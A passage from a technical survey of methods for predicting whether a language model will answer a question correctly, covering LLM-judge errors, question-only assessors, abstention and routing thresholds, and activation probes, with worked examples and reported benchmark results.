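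The judge's error rates can also differ between target models. Suppose two models are both right 30% of the time, but the second writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge rejects only 75% of them. The judge then reports 39% accuracy for the first model and 46% for the second. Correcting the second model's score using the judge's error rates on the first would give about 39%, still well above its true accuracy.

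### Training a predictor on a judge's verdicts

Judge errors cause a different problem when the verdicts become training labels for a question-only predictor, which then learns to predict the judge's decisions. Let p(x) be the target model's true chance of answering question x correctly. With enough data, the predictor converges on

p_J(x) = s(x) p(x) + (1 − c(x))(1 − p(x))

which is the chance that the judge will pass the answer. Here s(x) and c(x) are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on questions like x.

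If s and c are the same for every question, the predictions are inaccurate but stay in the right order, as with the faulty checker described earlier. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.85, a question that the target model never gets right receives 0.15, and the Everest question, with a true chance of 0.6, receives 0.63. Applying the inverse formula to each prediction would recover the true probabilities.

Error rates that vary by question can reverse the order. In an invented test set, half of the questions ask for explanations and half ask for short calculations. The target model's explanations are usually wrong but convincing, so the judge rejects only 40% of the wrong ones, compared with 95% of the wrong calculations.

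| | Explanations | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a correct answer | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Prediction learned from verdicts | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The same, corrected with the average error rates | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The predictor gives higher scores to questions the target model is more likely to get wrong. A system that used these scores to decide which questions to send to a person would send the ones the model is more likely to get right.

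Correcting the predictions with the judge's average error rates gives the right average but leaves them in the wrong order. Over the whole set, the judge rejects 60% of wrong answers, and using that figure in the inverse formula gives the last row of the table. That row averages 0.45, equal to the target model's true accuracy. The order doesn't change because a single pair of error rates shifts and stretches all the predictions in the same way.

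An evaluation with the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem. If the judge's verdicts are also the test labels, the predictor appears perfectly calibrated, because the judge passes 71% of the explanations. The predictor's AUROC on those labels is 0.56, weak but better than guessing. Against the true labels, its AUROC is 0.35, so a developer would do better by reversing its ranking.

More training data would only make the predictor better at predicting the judge's grades. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces the judge's own errors, since convincing writing affects its grades less when it has a known answer to match. To find the remaining errors, the developer needs a test set labelled by people or by a reliable program, with enough questions of each kind to show where the judge is wrong.

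## Predicting success from the question without running the model

Unlike reward models, verifiers and judges, a question-only predictor doesn't need a finished answer, so a developer can use it to decide whether to run the target model at all. The assessor, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2022, works entirely from outside the target model, using features of the question and a record of how the model did on earlier questions.

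### Training an assessor

Building an assessor for one target model takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a set of questions with known answers.
2. Compare each answer with the ground truth and record 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
3. Turn each question into numbers, called features. These can be simple facts, such as whether the question contains digits, or an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
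4. Train a classifier to predict the recorded successes and failures from the features.

For a new question, the developer computes the features and the classifier returns a probability of success. The target model doesn't run again.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, write the training objective in a general form. If f(xᵢ) stands for the features of question i, h for the classifier, and z(m, i) for the recorded result of target model m on that question, training minimises

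Σᵢ ℓ(h(f(xᵢ)), z(m, i))

A common choice for ℓ is the loss given earlier for outcome reward models, with z as the label.

Suppose ten training questions have identical features and the target model got six of them right. Predicting 0.6 for all ten gives an average loss of 0.67, the lowest possible, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.98. An assessor's score of 0.6 for the Everest question is therefore an estimate that the target model gets about 60% of similar-looking questions right.

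The label z(m, i) depends on both the model and the question. A verifier's label, such as "the reply 'about 70 °C' is correct", stays true whichever model wrote the reply, but "the model got the Everest question right" applies only to that model, and perhaps only with the same prompt and settings. A new target model therefore needs new labels, and developers may need them often because some companies retire old models when they release new ones.

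### An early test on spreadsheet data

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues believed their 2022 paper, *Reject Before You Run*, was the first study of assessors for language models. The target models had to convert messy spreadsheet entries into a standard format, for example by rewriting "Jul 2nd, 2019 13:37:37 (EDT)" as a date and time in Central European time. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

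The researchers trained one assessor for four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models, so its features described the target model as well as the question. These features included the model's number of parameters and the number of worked examples in the prompt, from zero to ten. Another 54 yes-or-no features described each piece of text, such as whether it contained an @ sign or began with a digit.

The classifier was a *random forest* that combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the training cases by a series of simple tests, such as whether the prompt contains more than three examples. It then predicts the outcome of a new case from the training cases that had the same test results.

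Most questions appeared many times in the data, with different target models and different numbers of examples. Zhou and colleagues put all versions of each question in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the assessor could have trained on one model's result on a question and then been tested on the same question.

The assessor reached an AUROC of 0.916 on the GPT-3 models. GPT-3's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its output, reached 0.929, but that confidence is available only after the model has run. The gap was wider for the largest model (0.917 against 0.944). The assessor's Brier score was also worse (0.135 against 0.110), mostly because its probabilities were less well calibrated.

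The AUROC of 0.916 may overstate how well the assessor told hard entries from easy ones, because GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the number of worked examples, which was one of the assessor's features. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with ten examples and 30% of the time with none, and the test cases are split equally between the two. A predictor that only counts the examples then has an AUROC of 0.81, although it gives the same score to every question with the same number of examples. GPT-3's confidence probably also did better as a predictor because of these differences in accuracy.

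### Reference questions for a new model

*100 instances is all you need* proposes a *generic assessor*, which learns from the results of many models at once to avoid collecting a full set of labels for each new target model. Its inputs are the question's features and a description of the target model. Companies often don't publish details such as a model's size or training data, so Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo describe each model by its results on a small set of *reference questions*.

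If g(m) is this list of results, for instance 1, 0, 1, 1 for a model that failed only the second of four reference questions, the generic assessor minimises

Σₘ Σᵢ ℓ(h(g(m), f(xᵢ)), z(m, i))

When a new model comes out, the developer runs it on the reference questions and gives the results to the assessor. Using 100 reference questions instead of 10,000 training questions takes 1% as many runs. This method works only if the developer already has full results for other models.

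The researchers tested the method on published results for 30 models and on their own results for OpenAI's models up to an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Their own results covered 22 existing datasets on various kinds of reasoning. When the test questions resembled the training questions, the generic assessor did about as well as assessors trained on a single model's full results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried.

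On unfamiliar kinds of question, every assessor became much less accurate and no method was clearly best. The researchers took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict. The features could also be the cause. An embedding mainly represents what a text is about, so "What is 17 + 25?" and "What is 1,738,292 + 9,384,781?" may have similar embeddings even if the target model is much more likely to answer one correctly than the other.

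### Accuracy-rejection curves

AUROC measures how well an assessor ranks questions, but a user also needs to know how many questions the target model can safely answer. PredictaBoard, the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, therefore scores a target model and its assessor as a pair. Scoring the assessor alone would favour a target model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable.

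The benchmark contains the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Assessors are trained on one part of these results and tested on another. The benchmark also includes results for 38 of the models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. These are used to test how well an assessor trained on MMLU-Pro does on unfamiliar material.

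Assessors may not see the target model's answers, partly so that they can't rely indirectly on the accepted answer, which nobody has when the system is in use.

The benchmark's main tool is the *accuracy-rejection curve*. The developer rejects all questions whose predicted chance of success is below a threshold, then measures the target model's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this at increasing thresholds gives the curve. The table shows an invented example with ten questions, including the Everest question at 0.60.

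| Predicted chance | Target model's answer | Share rejected if this is the last question accepted | Accuracy on accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 90% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 0.90 | Right | 80% | 2/2 = 100% |
| 0.85 | Right | 70% | 3/3 = 100% |
| 0.80 | Right | 60% | 4/4 = 100% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 50% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.60 (Everest) | Right | 40% | 5/6 = 83% |
| 0.50 | Right | 30% | 6/7 = 86% |
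| 0.40 | Wrong | 20% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 0.30 | Right | 10% | 7/9 = 78% |
| 0.10 | Wrong | 0% | 7/10 = 70% |

From the bottom up, accuracy starts at 70% with no rejections and generally rises with the threshold. It falls whenever the assessor rejects a question that the model would have answered correctly, such as the one at 0.30.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report the largest share of questions that the system can accept while keeping its error rate below a given tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, the system in the example can accept seven questions, or 70%, because only one of the seven answers is wrong. With a tolerance of 10%, the share falls to 40%, because accepting any question below 0.80 would also mean accepting the wrong answer at 0.70.

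The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds. Here it is about 0.89, compared with about 0.70 for rejecting questions at random and 0.95 for an assessor that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The target model's accuracy also limits the area, because even a perfect assessor can't make the model answer more questions correctly.

Estimating a low error rate takes many more than ten questions. A model that is right 80% of the time still has a 41% chance of getting four out of four right. A developer needs about 59 accepted questions, all answered correctly, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. These questions should not be the ones used to choose the threshold, or the result will look better than it is.

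The first results on PredictaBoard were poor. Pacchiardi and colleagues combined four kinds of text embedding with three classifiers, giving 12 assessors for each of the 41 models. On MMLU-Pro, most assessors did little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors weren't competitive with these simple methods.

At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs could accept a good share of questions, partly because the most accurate target model was right 75% of the time without any rejections. The share fell sharply at tolerances of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero at stricter ones. The best pair at one tolerance wasn't always the best at another, so developers should compare pairs at the error rate their application allows. On BIG-Bench Hard, the accepted shares were lower and different pairs did best.

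### Rating what a question demands

Better features might make assessors more useful on unfamiliar questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace embeddings with ratings of what each question demands. They call the method ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

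ADeLe has 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five cover knowledge, including the natural, social, applied and formal sciences. The other two are *atypicality*, which measures how unlike common material a question is, and *volume*, which measures how much work it involves. For instance, ten easy additions that must all be right have a high volume but demand little mathematical ability.

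Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A separate rating from 0 to 100, called *unguessability*, measures how hard it is to get the answer by luck. It is low for a multiple-choice question with few options and high for an open question. The Everest question might get 2 for knowledge of the natural sciences, 1 for quantitative reasoning, 0 for understanding other people's minds, and a high unguessability rating.

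The levels are meant to have a fixed meaning that doesn't depend on which models or tests are current. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, a question is at level l if there is a more than 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 10^l would answer it correctly. If people succeed independently, about 26% of people can answer a level 1 question, and about 0.3% can answer a level 3 question.

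In practice, GPT-4o assigns the ratings using a written rubric with example questions for each level, rather than tests on people. Human raters generally agreed with its ratings, but the levels may not match the definition exactly. The preprint suggests that the Sally-Anne test could be at level 4 for understanding other minds. Most schoolchildren can pass this test, which requires realising that Sally will look for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it.

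The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks, and ran 15 target models on them. They estimated each model's *ability* on each scale as the demand level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, using only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can help explain individual failures. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

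The main predictor is a random forest that takes the question's 19 ratings, rather than these abilities, and returns a probability of success. Each target model has its own forest and needs its own success labels, but the same ratings can be reused for any number of target models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses them this way to train its own assessors.

Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with a random forest based on word embeddings and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. They ran three tests. In the easiest, the test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions. In the second, they left whole tasks out of training, and in the third, they left out whole benchmarks. The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 target models, weighted toward the more accurate models.

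| Test questions from | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

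On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, but gave better-calibrated probabilities. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the predictors based on embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, and their AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.398. They had probably learned which topics and styles went with success in the training benchmarks, and those patterns didn't hold in the new ones.

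These results suggest that earlier assessors did poorly on unfamiliar questions partly because of their features. But the AUROCs aren't directly comparable with PredictaBoard's 0.7. ADeLe combines tasks of very different difficulty, so a predictor can score better by recognising that one task is harder than another, just as the spreadsheet assessor did by counting examples. PredictaBoard's assessors had to rank questions from a single benchmark.

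The advantage was also small for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In predicting GPT-4o's success on new benchmarks, the demand ratings had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with the fine-tuned model's 0.740. For the reasoning model o1, the figures were 0.710 and 0.704, although the demand ratings were much better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues think the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough for the strongest models to fail. Today's models are stronger still, so the current scales may predict their failures less well unless researchers add harder questions and higher levels.

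The most informative rating was "calibrating knowns and unknowns", which measures how much a question requires recognising what one does and doesn't know. Unguessability was second. In the supplement, a predictor with only the six most important ratings usually lost 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC. A predictor with only atypicality, volume and unguessability also did fairly well, so some of ADeLe's accuracy comes from the format and familiarity of questions rather than the abilities they require.

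Some errors will remain even with better scales, because two wordings of a question can get the same ratings but different answers from the target model. Language models also graded the answers, so the labels carry the risks described in the previous section.

Training the random forest on demand ratings took four seconds per target model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning the Llama model took 300 hours on one V100 graphics card. But before the random forest can make a prediction, a language model must rate each new question using long rubrics. If the target model is small, rating a question may take more compute than answering it.

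### Abstaining before the model runs

An assessor lets a system reject a question before running the model. The system can then pass the question to a person or a stronger model, or tell the user that it can't answer reliably. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou and colleagues note that the decision to reject depends on the predicted chance of success, the value of a correct answer and the cost of running the model.

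Suppose a correct answer is worth V, a wrong one does harm L, running the model costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. Running the model is worthwhile if

pV − (1 − p)L − c > 0

which gives the threshold

p > (L + c)/(V + L)

With V = 1, L = 3 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.775, so the system should reject the Everest question at 0.6. In the ten-question example, it would accept the first four questions. If a wrong answer did no harm, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and the system would reject only questions on which the model almost always fails.

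A fixed threshold needs calibrated probabilities. If an assessor halved all its predictions, none could reach a threshold of 0.775 and the system would reject every question. This makes ADeLe's calibration results at least as important for abstention as its AUROC. A developer can also choose the threshold from an accuracy-rejection curve. The assessor then only has to rank questions correctly, but the curve has to come from questions like those users will ask.

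An assessor can first remove the questions on which the model will predictably fail, and a verifier or judge can then check the answers to the rest. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that people may trust a system too much because it has an assessor. In the ten-question example, a user who sees only the seven accepted questions still gets one wrong answer, with no sign that it is wrong.

### Routing between models

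A *router* chooses which of several models should answer a question, often to save money by using an expensive model only when it is likely to help. With an assessor for each model, the router can compare their chances of success. If p_w and p_s are the chances for the weaker and the stronger model, and d is the extra cost of the stronger one, it is worth using when

(p_s − p_w)(V + L) > d

This rule depends on the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. Suppose the weaker model has a 30% chance on question A and the stronger one 35%, while on question B the chances are 60% and 95%. If the budget allows only one call to the stronger model, a router that sends it the question the weaker model is more likely to get wrong will send A, and the expected number of correct answers across both questions will be 0.95. Sending B instead gives 1.25.

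*ThinkJev* (2026) gives a real example of models that can answer at once or think first. The Qwen3.5 models it covers had accuracies of 51% to 62% when answering immediately and 77% to 83% after thinking. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the confidence of the immediate answer predicted whether that answer was right with an AUROC of 0.803. A second score, which needed no training, had a lower AUROC of 0.705 but was better for deciding when to think. Its low values identified decisions that thinking would fix, whereas many of the low-confidence answers stayed wrong after thinking. The confidence score isn't a question-only predictor, because it needs a quick run of the model, but a router based only on an assessor for the weaker model can similarly send questions to a stronger model that also gets them wrong.

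Many routers learn directly which model to choose, without estimating each model's probability of success. The training labels determine which model counts as better. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routers that learn from people's preferences and choose a model before any answer is generated. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) predicts which model's answer a particular user would choose. For one test, 40 people each picked their favourite of ten models' answers to each of 80 questions.

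A router like this predicts preference from the question alone, which is the fourth combination in the earlier grid of soft quality and correctness. If users prefer friendly paragraphs, it may send the Everest question to a model that writes a pleasant reply with the wrong answer, 85 °C, even if a terser model usually gets such questions right.

*RouteLLM* (2024) gives some evidence that preference labels may be poor training data for predicting success on questions with right answers. Its routers, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, send each question to either GPT-4 or a cheaper model. The better ones clearly beat random choice on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. On MMLU, where each question has one correct answer, all of them were about as poor as random choice.

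The researchers attribute this to MMLU questions being unlike the ones people ask on Chatbot Arena. The difference between preference and correctness may also have contributed, but the comparison can't separate the two explanations. On another test where the vote-trained routers did badly, adding labels from a GPT-4 judge helped. The best router then needed 17% fewer calls to GPT-4 than random routing to close the same share of the gap between the two models.

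Adding judge labels to votes also makes the router predict a mixture of human and GPT-4 preferences, in proportions that depend on how many labels of each kind the developer used. A 0.8 probability that GPT-4 would win isn't the probability that its answer will be right, since both models may fail on a hard question or succeed on an easy one. To use the same system for abstention, a developer would still need an assessor trained on correctness.

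## Predicting success from the model's internal activations

An assessor never runs the target model, so it has to predict from indirect evidence whether the model can recall a particular fact. Researchers can get more direct evidence from the target model's activations after it reads the question and before it starts answering. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these activations. Using one requires only a single pass over the question, which usually takes far less compute than generating an answer. But it also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed commercial models generally don't have.

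### P(IK) and P(True)

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied two ways a language model can estimate its own correctness.

*P(True)* is the model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. The model first writes an answer. Researchers then show it the question and that answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "true" as the next word. The method needs no training, although the prompt can include worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues found that the estimate improved when they showed the model several of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them.

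*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question, made without considering a particular answer. The model needs training to make this estimate, so the researchers sampled answers to many questions, checked them against the accepted ones, and fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicts success.

P(True) therefore belongs with the answer-conditioned models described earlier, and P(IK) is a question-only predictor. If both were perfectly accurate, P(IK) would be the average of P(True) over the answers the model might give:

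P(IK) = Σ_y π(y | x) · P(True | x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. Suppose the model answers the Everest question with "70 °C" 60% of the time and "85 °C" 40% of the time, and P(True) is 0.9 for the first answer and 0.15 for the second. Then P(IK) should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. In practice, P(IK) and P(True) come from different procedures, so P(IK) needn't equal this weighted average.

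P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful material, such as source documents or hints for a maths problem, but it was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that the original experiments used older proprietary models and that Anthropic released no code, so they tested a simpler version of the method on open models.

### The difference-of-means probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of several thousand numbers for every token. The numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token of the question is therefore the first place where the activations can reflect the whole question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built their probe from the activations at that token:

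1. Give the target model three worked examples and a question, and save the activations at the question's last token.
2. Let the model answer, and record whether the answer is right.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then average the activations separately for the questions it got right (μ_true) and the ones it got wrong (μ_false).
4. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w = μ_true − μ_false.
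5. For a new question with activations h, measure how far h lies along that direction.

With μ as the midpoint between the two averages, the last step is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose there are only two numbers per token, with μ_true = (4, 3) and μ_false = (1, −1). Then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with h = (3, 2) has a score of (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.1. The score is positive, so the question falls on the side of those the model got right.

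The researchers chose this simple method because they wanted to know whether a single direction in the activations separates future successes from failures, though a more flexible classifier might predict better. Finding the direction also takes little data. About 160 trivia questions gave a reasonably good one, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

To choose the layer, they compared directions from different layers using 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this purpose. Early layers did poorly, and performance mostly levelled off around the middle layers. They then trained the final direction on other TriviaQA questions and tested it, without retraining, on five more datasets. Three of these ask for facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The fourth has single sums, such as 5 plus 2, and the fifth,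 GSM8K, has school maths problems that take several steps.

The table shows the AUROC for each target model. The last three rows show averages across the six models and add two methods for comparison: an assessor trained on embeddings of the same trivia questions, and the percentage the model outputs when asked how confident it is that it can answer.

| Target model | Layer | TriviaQA | Cities | People | Olympics | Sums | GSM8K |
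|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
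| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| Average, probe | | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Average, assessor | | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Average, stated confidence | | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

On trivia, which both methods were trained on, the assessor was slightly better than the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six models. The probe had the advantage on unfamiliar factual questions and on sums, where the assessors did no better than guessing. This fits the earlier results for assessors based on embeddings, which also did poorly on new benchmarks.

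Stated confidence was the weakest method overall, although Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on sums had an AUROC of 0.913, higher than the probe's. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, stated confidence was no better than chance (0.502), while the probe reached 0.804. A model's activations can evidently contain information about success that doesn't appear in what the model writes about itself.

Some results suggest that the probe measures something like familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring mistakes was a near miss, 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. Models sometimes replied "I don't know" despite instructions to answer, and those questions had the lowest scores. The researchers counted such replies as incorrect during training, so the direction may partly separate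 questions the model will attempt from ones it will decline.

Directions trained on the smaller datasets often transferred badly, and most were nearly perpendicular to one another. Each probably reflected features of one kind of question that happened to correlate with success. TriviaQA covers many topics, which may be why its direction transferred best.

### Failed transfer and missing signals

On GSM8K, the trivia direction was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.499 for Llama 3.3 70B. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual correctness and correctness in mathematical reasoning along different directions.

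Despite this result, the same study has evidence that the activations contain information about success in mathematics. A yes-or-no classifier based on the trivia direction was right about 50% of the time on GSM8K for every model, but one trained on GSM8K was right 65% to 67% of the time. Moving from layer 76 to layer 32 also raised the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.625, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layer by its GSM8K results.

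The answer format may also have made prediction harder. The examples in the GSM8K prompt gave a final number without any working, so the models mostly had to solve several steps at once. They got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. The trivia direction did well on single sums, which need no intermediate steps.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and let the models write out their reasoning. They used logistic regression, which fits a weight for each activation to the right-or-wrong labels instead of subtracting two averages, and searched for the best layer and the best position among the last few tokens of the prompt. Each label recorded whether the most common of five sampled answers was correct. The table gives AUROCs on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K.

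| Target model | Trained and tested on MATH | Trained and tested on GSM8K | Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.739 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.850 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
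| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.860 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

Activations before the first word of an answer predict success in mathematics, and for six of the seven models a probe trained on one set of maths problems also worked on another. The earlier study's difficulty came at least partly from the move from trivia to mathematics. It's hard to say how much of the difference in results this explains, because the two studies also used different models, kinds of probe and ways of answering.

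### More reasoning and harder predictions

A model's success might be harder to predict from the question alone when it reasons at length before answering, since more can happen between the question and the answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased the model's accuracy but lowered the probe's average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64.

That average covers three tests, and about four fifths of the fall comes from the smallest, AIME 2025. This competition for strong school students has only 30 questions. With high reasoning effort, the model got 28 right and 2 wrong, so AUROC is computed from just 56 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Moving one of the two wrong answers up or down the ranking can change the result a great deal. On MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, the AUROC stayed almost the same (0.848 with low effort and 0.855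 with high).

The evidence of a decline is better on a larger set of problems from the AMC, another school competition, where the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691 over 2,975 test questions. Longer reasoning therefore seems to weaken the signal on some kinds of problem but not on others.

The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results, so the researchers could check whether the probes were merely detecting what people find hard. Probes trained on the human ratings matched them closely, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Probes trained on the target model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Noisy labels probably explain part of this gap, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from just five attempts per question. But the probes trained on the model's success rate predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so they were detecting more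 than what students find hard.

The researchers then used the probes to route questions among two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. The router scored 92.1% on MATH at a cost of $12.56, compared with 92.0% and $40 for using high effort on every question. Medium effort on every question scored 91.4% and cost about $11.80, so a developer could get most of the saving without a probe. The alternatives differed more on AIME, where the router matched the 93% accuracy of high effort at 37% lower cost, though again on only 30 questions.

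### Code and the problem of simple clues

Code is convenient for training probes because unit tests can label each solution as correct or incorrect. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The model passed 40% of them on the first attempt. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks it would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

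A probe can get a high score by detecting something simple about the prompt. Longer tasks tend to be harder, and the number of tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the influence of length from the activations. For each of the 2,560 numbers at a layer, he fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt's length L, and kept only what the line didn't explain:

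h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL)

The probe's AUROC on what remained was 0.842. Most of its success therefore doesn't come from a simple relationship with length.

Besides length, the words in a task can help predict success. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, where the label was whether at least one of five attempts passed. For two Qwen models specialised in code, probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, while a classifier that used only the words in the task reached 0.86 and 0.84. For the DeepSeek model, the classifier slightly beat the probe (0.83 against 0.81). Word frequencies may reveal the type of problem, and some types are much harder than others. Di Cicco didn't test words or difficulty levels as rival explanations. He also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so some solutions may have failed because they were cut off.

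The evidence for code thus shows that activations predict success well, but it is weaker evidence that they contain much information a good classifier couldn't get from the text of the task.

### Activations partway through an answer

A probe can also read activations after the model has started to write. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times, with some randomness. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning.

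An earlier version of the study cut off each response just before its "final answer" line, which was assumed to be before the model had given its answer. But in 56% of the usable responses, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning, so the probe might have been checking an answer that was already there. Kirin's newer test leaves out any text in which the model has stated an answer.

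On these early fragments, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the average probability that the model assigned to its own words. The advantage looked smaller on a second set of 1,164 questions, where word probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Adding the activations raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the gain was real.

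Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting how hard the question was. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the result is clearly better than chance but not precise. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and for another version of the model.

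A question-only predictor would give both replies in every such pair the same score, but a probe that reads the first words of reasoning has some evidence about which reply is coming. For example, if the model starts by recalling a height of 4,500 metres for the summit, the final temperature will probably be wrong.

Anyone who reads the text may be able to see such evidence. In Kirin's study, a language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. The probe also no longer helped decide when to abstain once several complete answers were available, because agreement among the answers already provided that information.

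Probes can also evaluate a finished answer. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026) subtracts the activations at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, then checks whether the difference is closer to the average for correct solutions or for incorrect ones. Choosing among 64 sampled answers this way gave a small model 70.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for a majority vote.

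For code, *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) also ranks finished programs by their activations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses a similar method, comparing the activations for a passing and a failing program written for the same task to find the direction in which such pairs differ most. These probes act as verifiers, so their results don't show what can be learned from a model's activations before it answers.

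### Self-prediction against prediction by another model

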